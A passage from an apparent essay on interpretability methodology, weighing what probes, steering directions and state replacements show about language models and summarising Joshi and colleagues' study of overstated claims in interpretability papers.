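| A probe separates true statements from false ones | An analyst can read this difference from the layer, on similar statements | The model uses the difference |
| Adding a direction makes answers more truthful | The direction gives some control over truthfulness on the tested prompts | The model's own assessment of truth lies along this direction |
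| Replacing a state makes answers more truthful on average | Changing this state is enough to shift the answers | The state is necessary, or is the only route |
| Replacing a state in one run corrects one answer | This change would have corrected this answer | The same change would correct other answers |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, meaning examples in which the relevant concept is known to have changed. That seems too pessimistic about the last row, because an analyst can easily check a claim about replacing a particular state by rerunning the same prompt with that replacement. It is harder to know what the replacement changed. If it altered the model's confidence or tone as well as its assessment of the statement, the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if only the assessment had been different.

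In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Many of these mismatches came from verbs such as "encodes", and many from writing "the circuit" when the experiment had found a circuit but hadn't shown it was the only one. One reader may take a verb as a strong causal claim while another takes it as a loose convention, so they don't conclude that the findings were wrong.

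They also propose that different uses require different degrees of certainty about the internal variables. Classifying inputs requires only a description in which a straight boundary separates the classes, and many descriptions meet this requirement. Steering requires the right subspace for a concept, though not necessarily the right axes within it. Editing a single fact requires the individual variables, because editing a mixture of two variables would change both. This ordering fits the AxBench results, where many methods detected concepts well but few steered well. Unless a proper edit must also replace the old fact, the ordering fits less well with ROME, which can change an answer without finding the variable that carries it.

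Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, think the field should worry less about such questions and judge methods by measurable success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is evidence about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. In the price task, for example, an analyst who looked only at results on familiar inputs would have chosen the probe, which failed when the currency changed.
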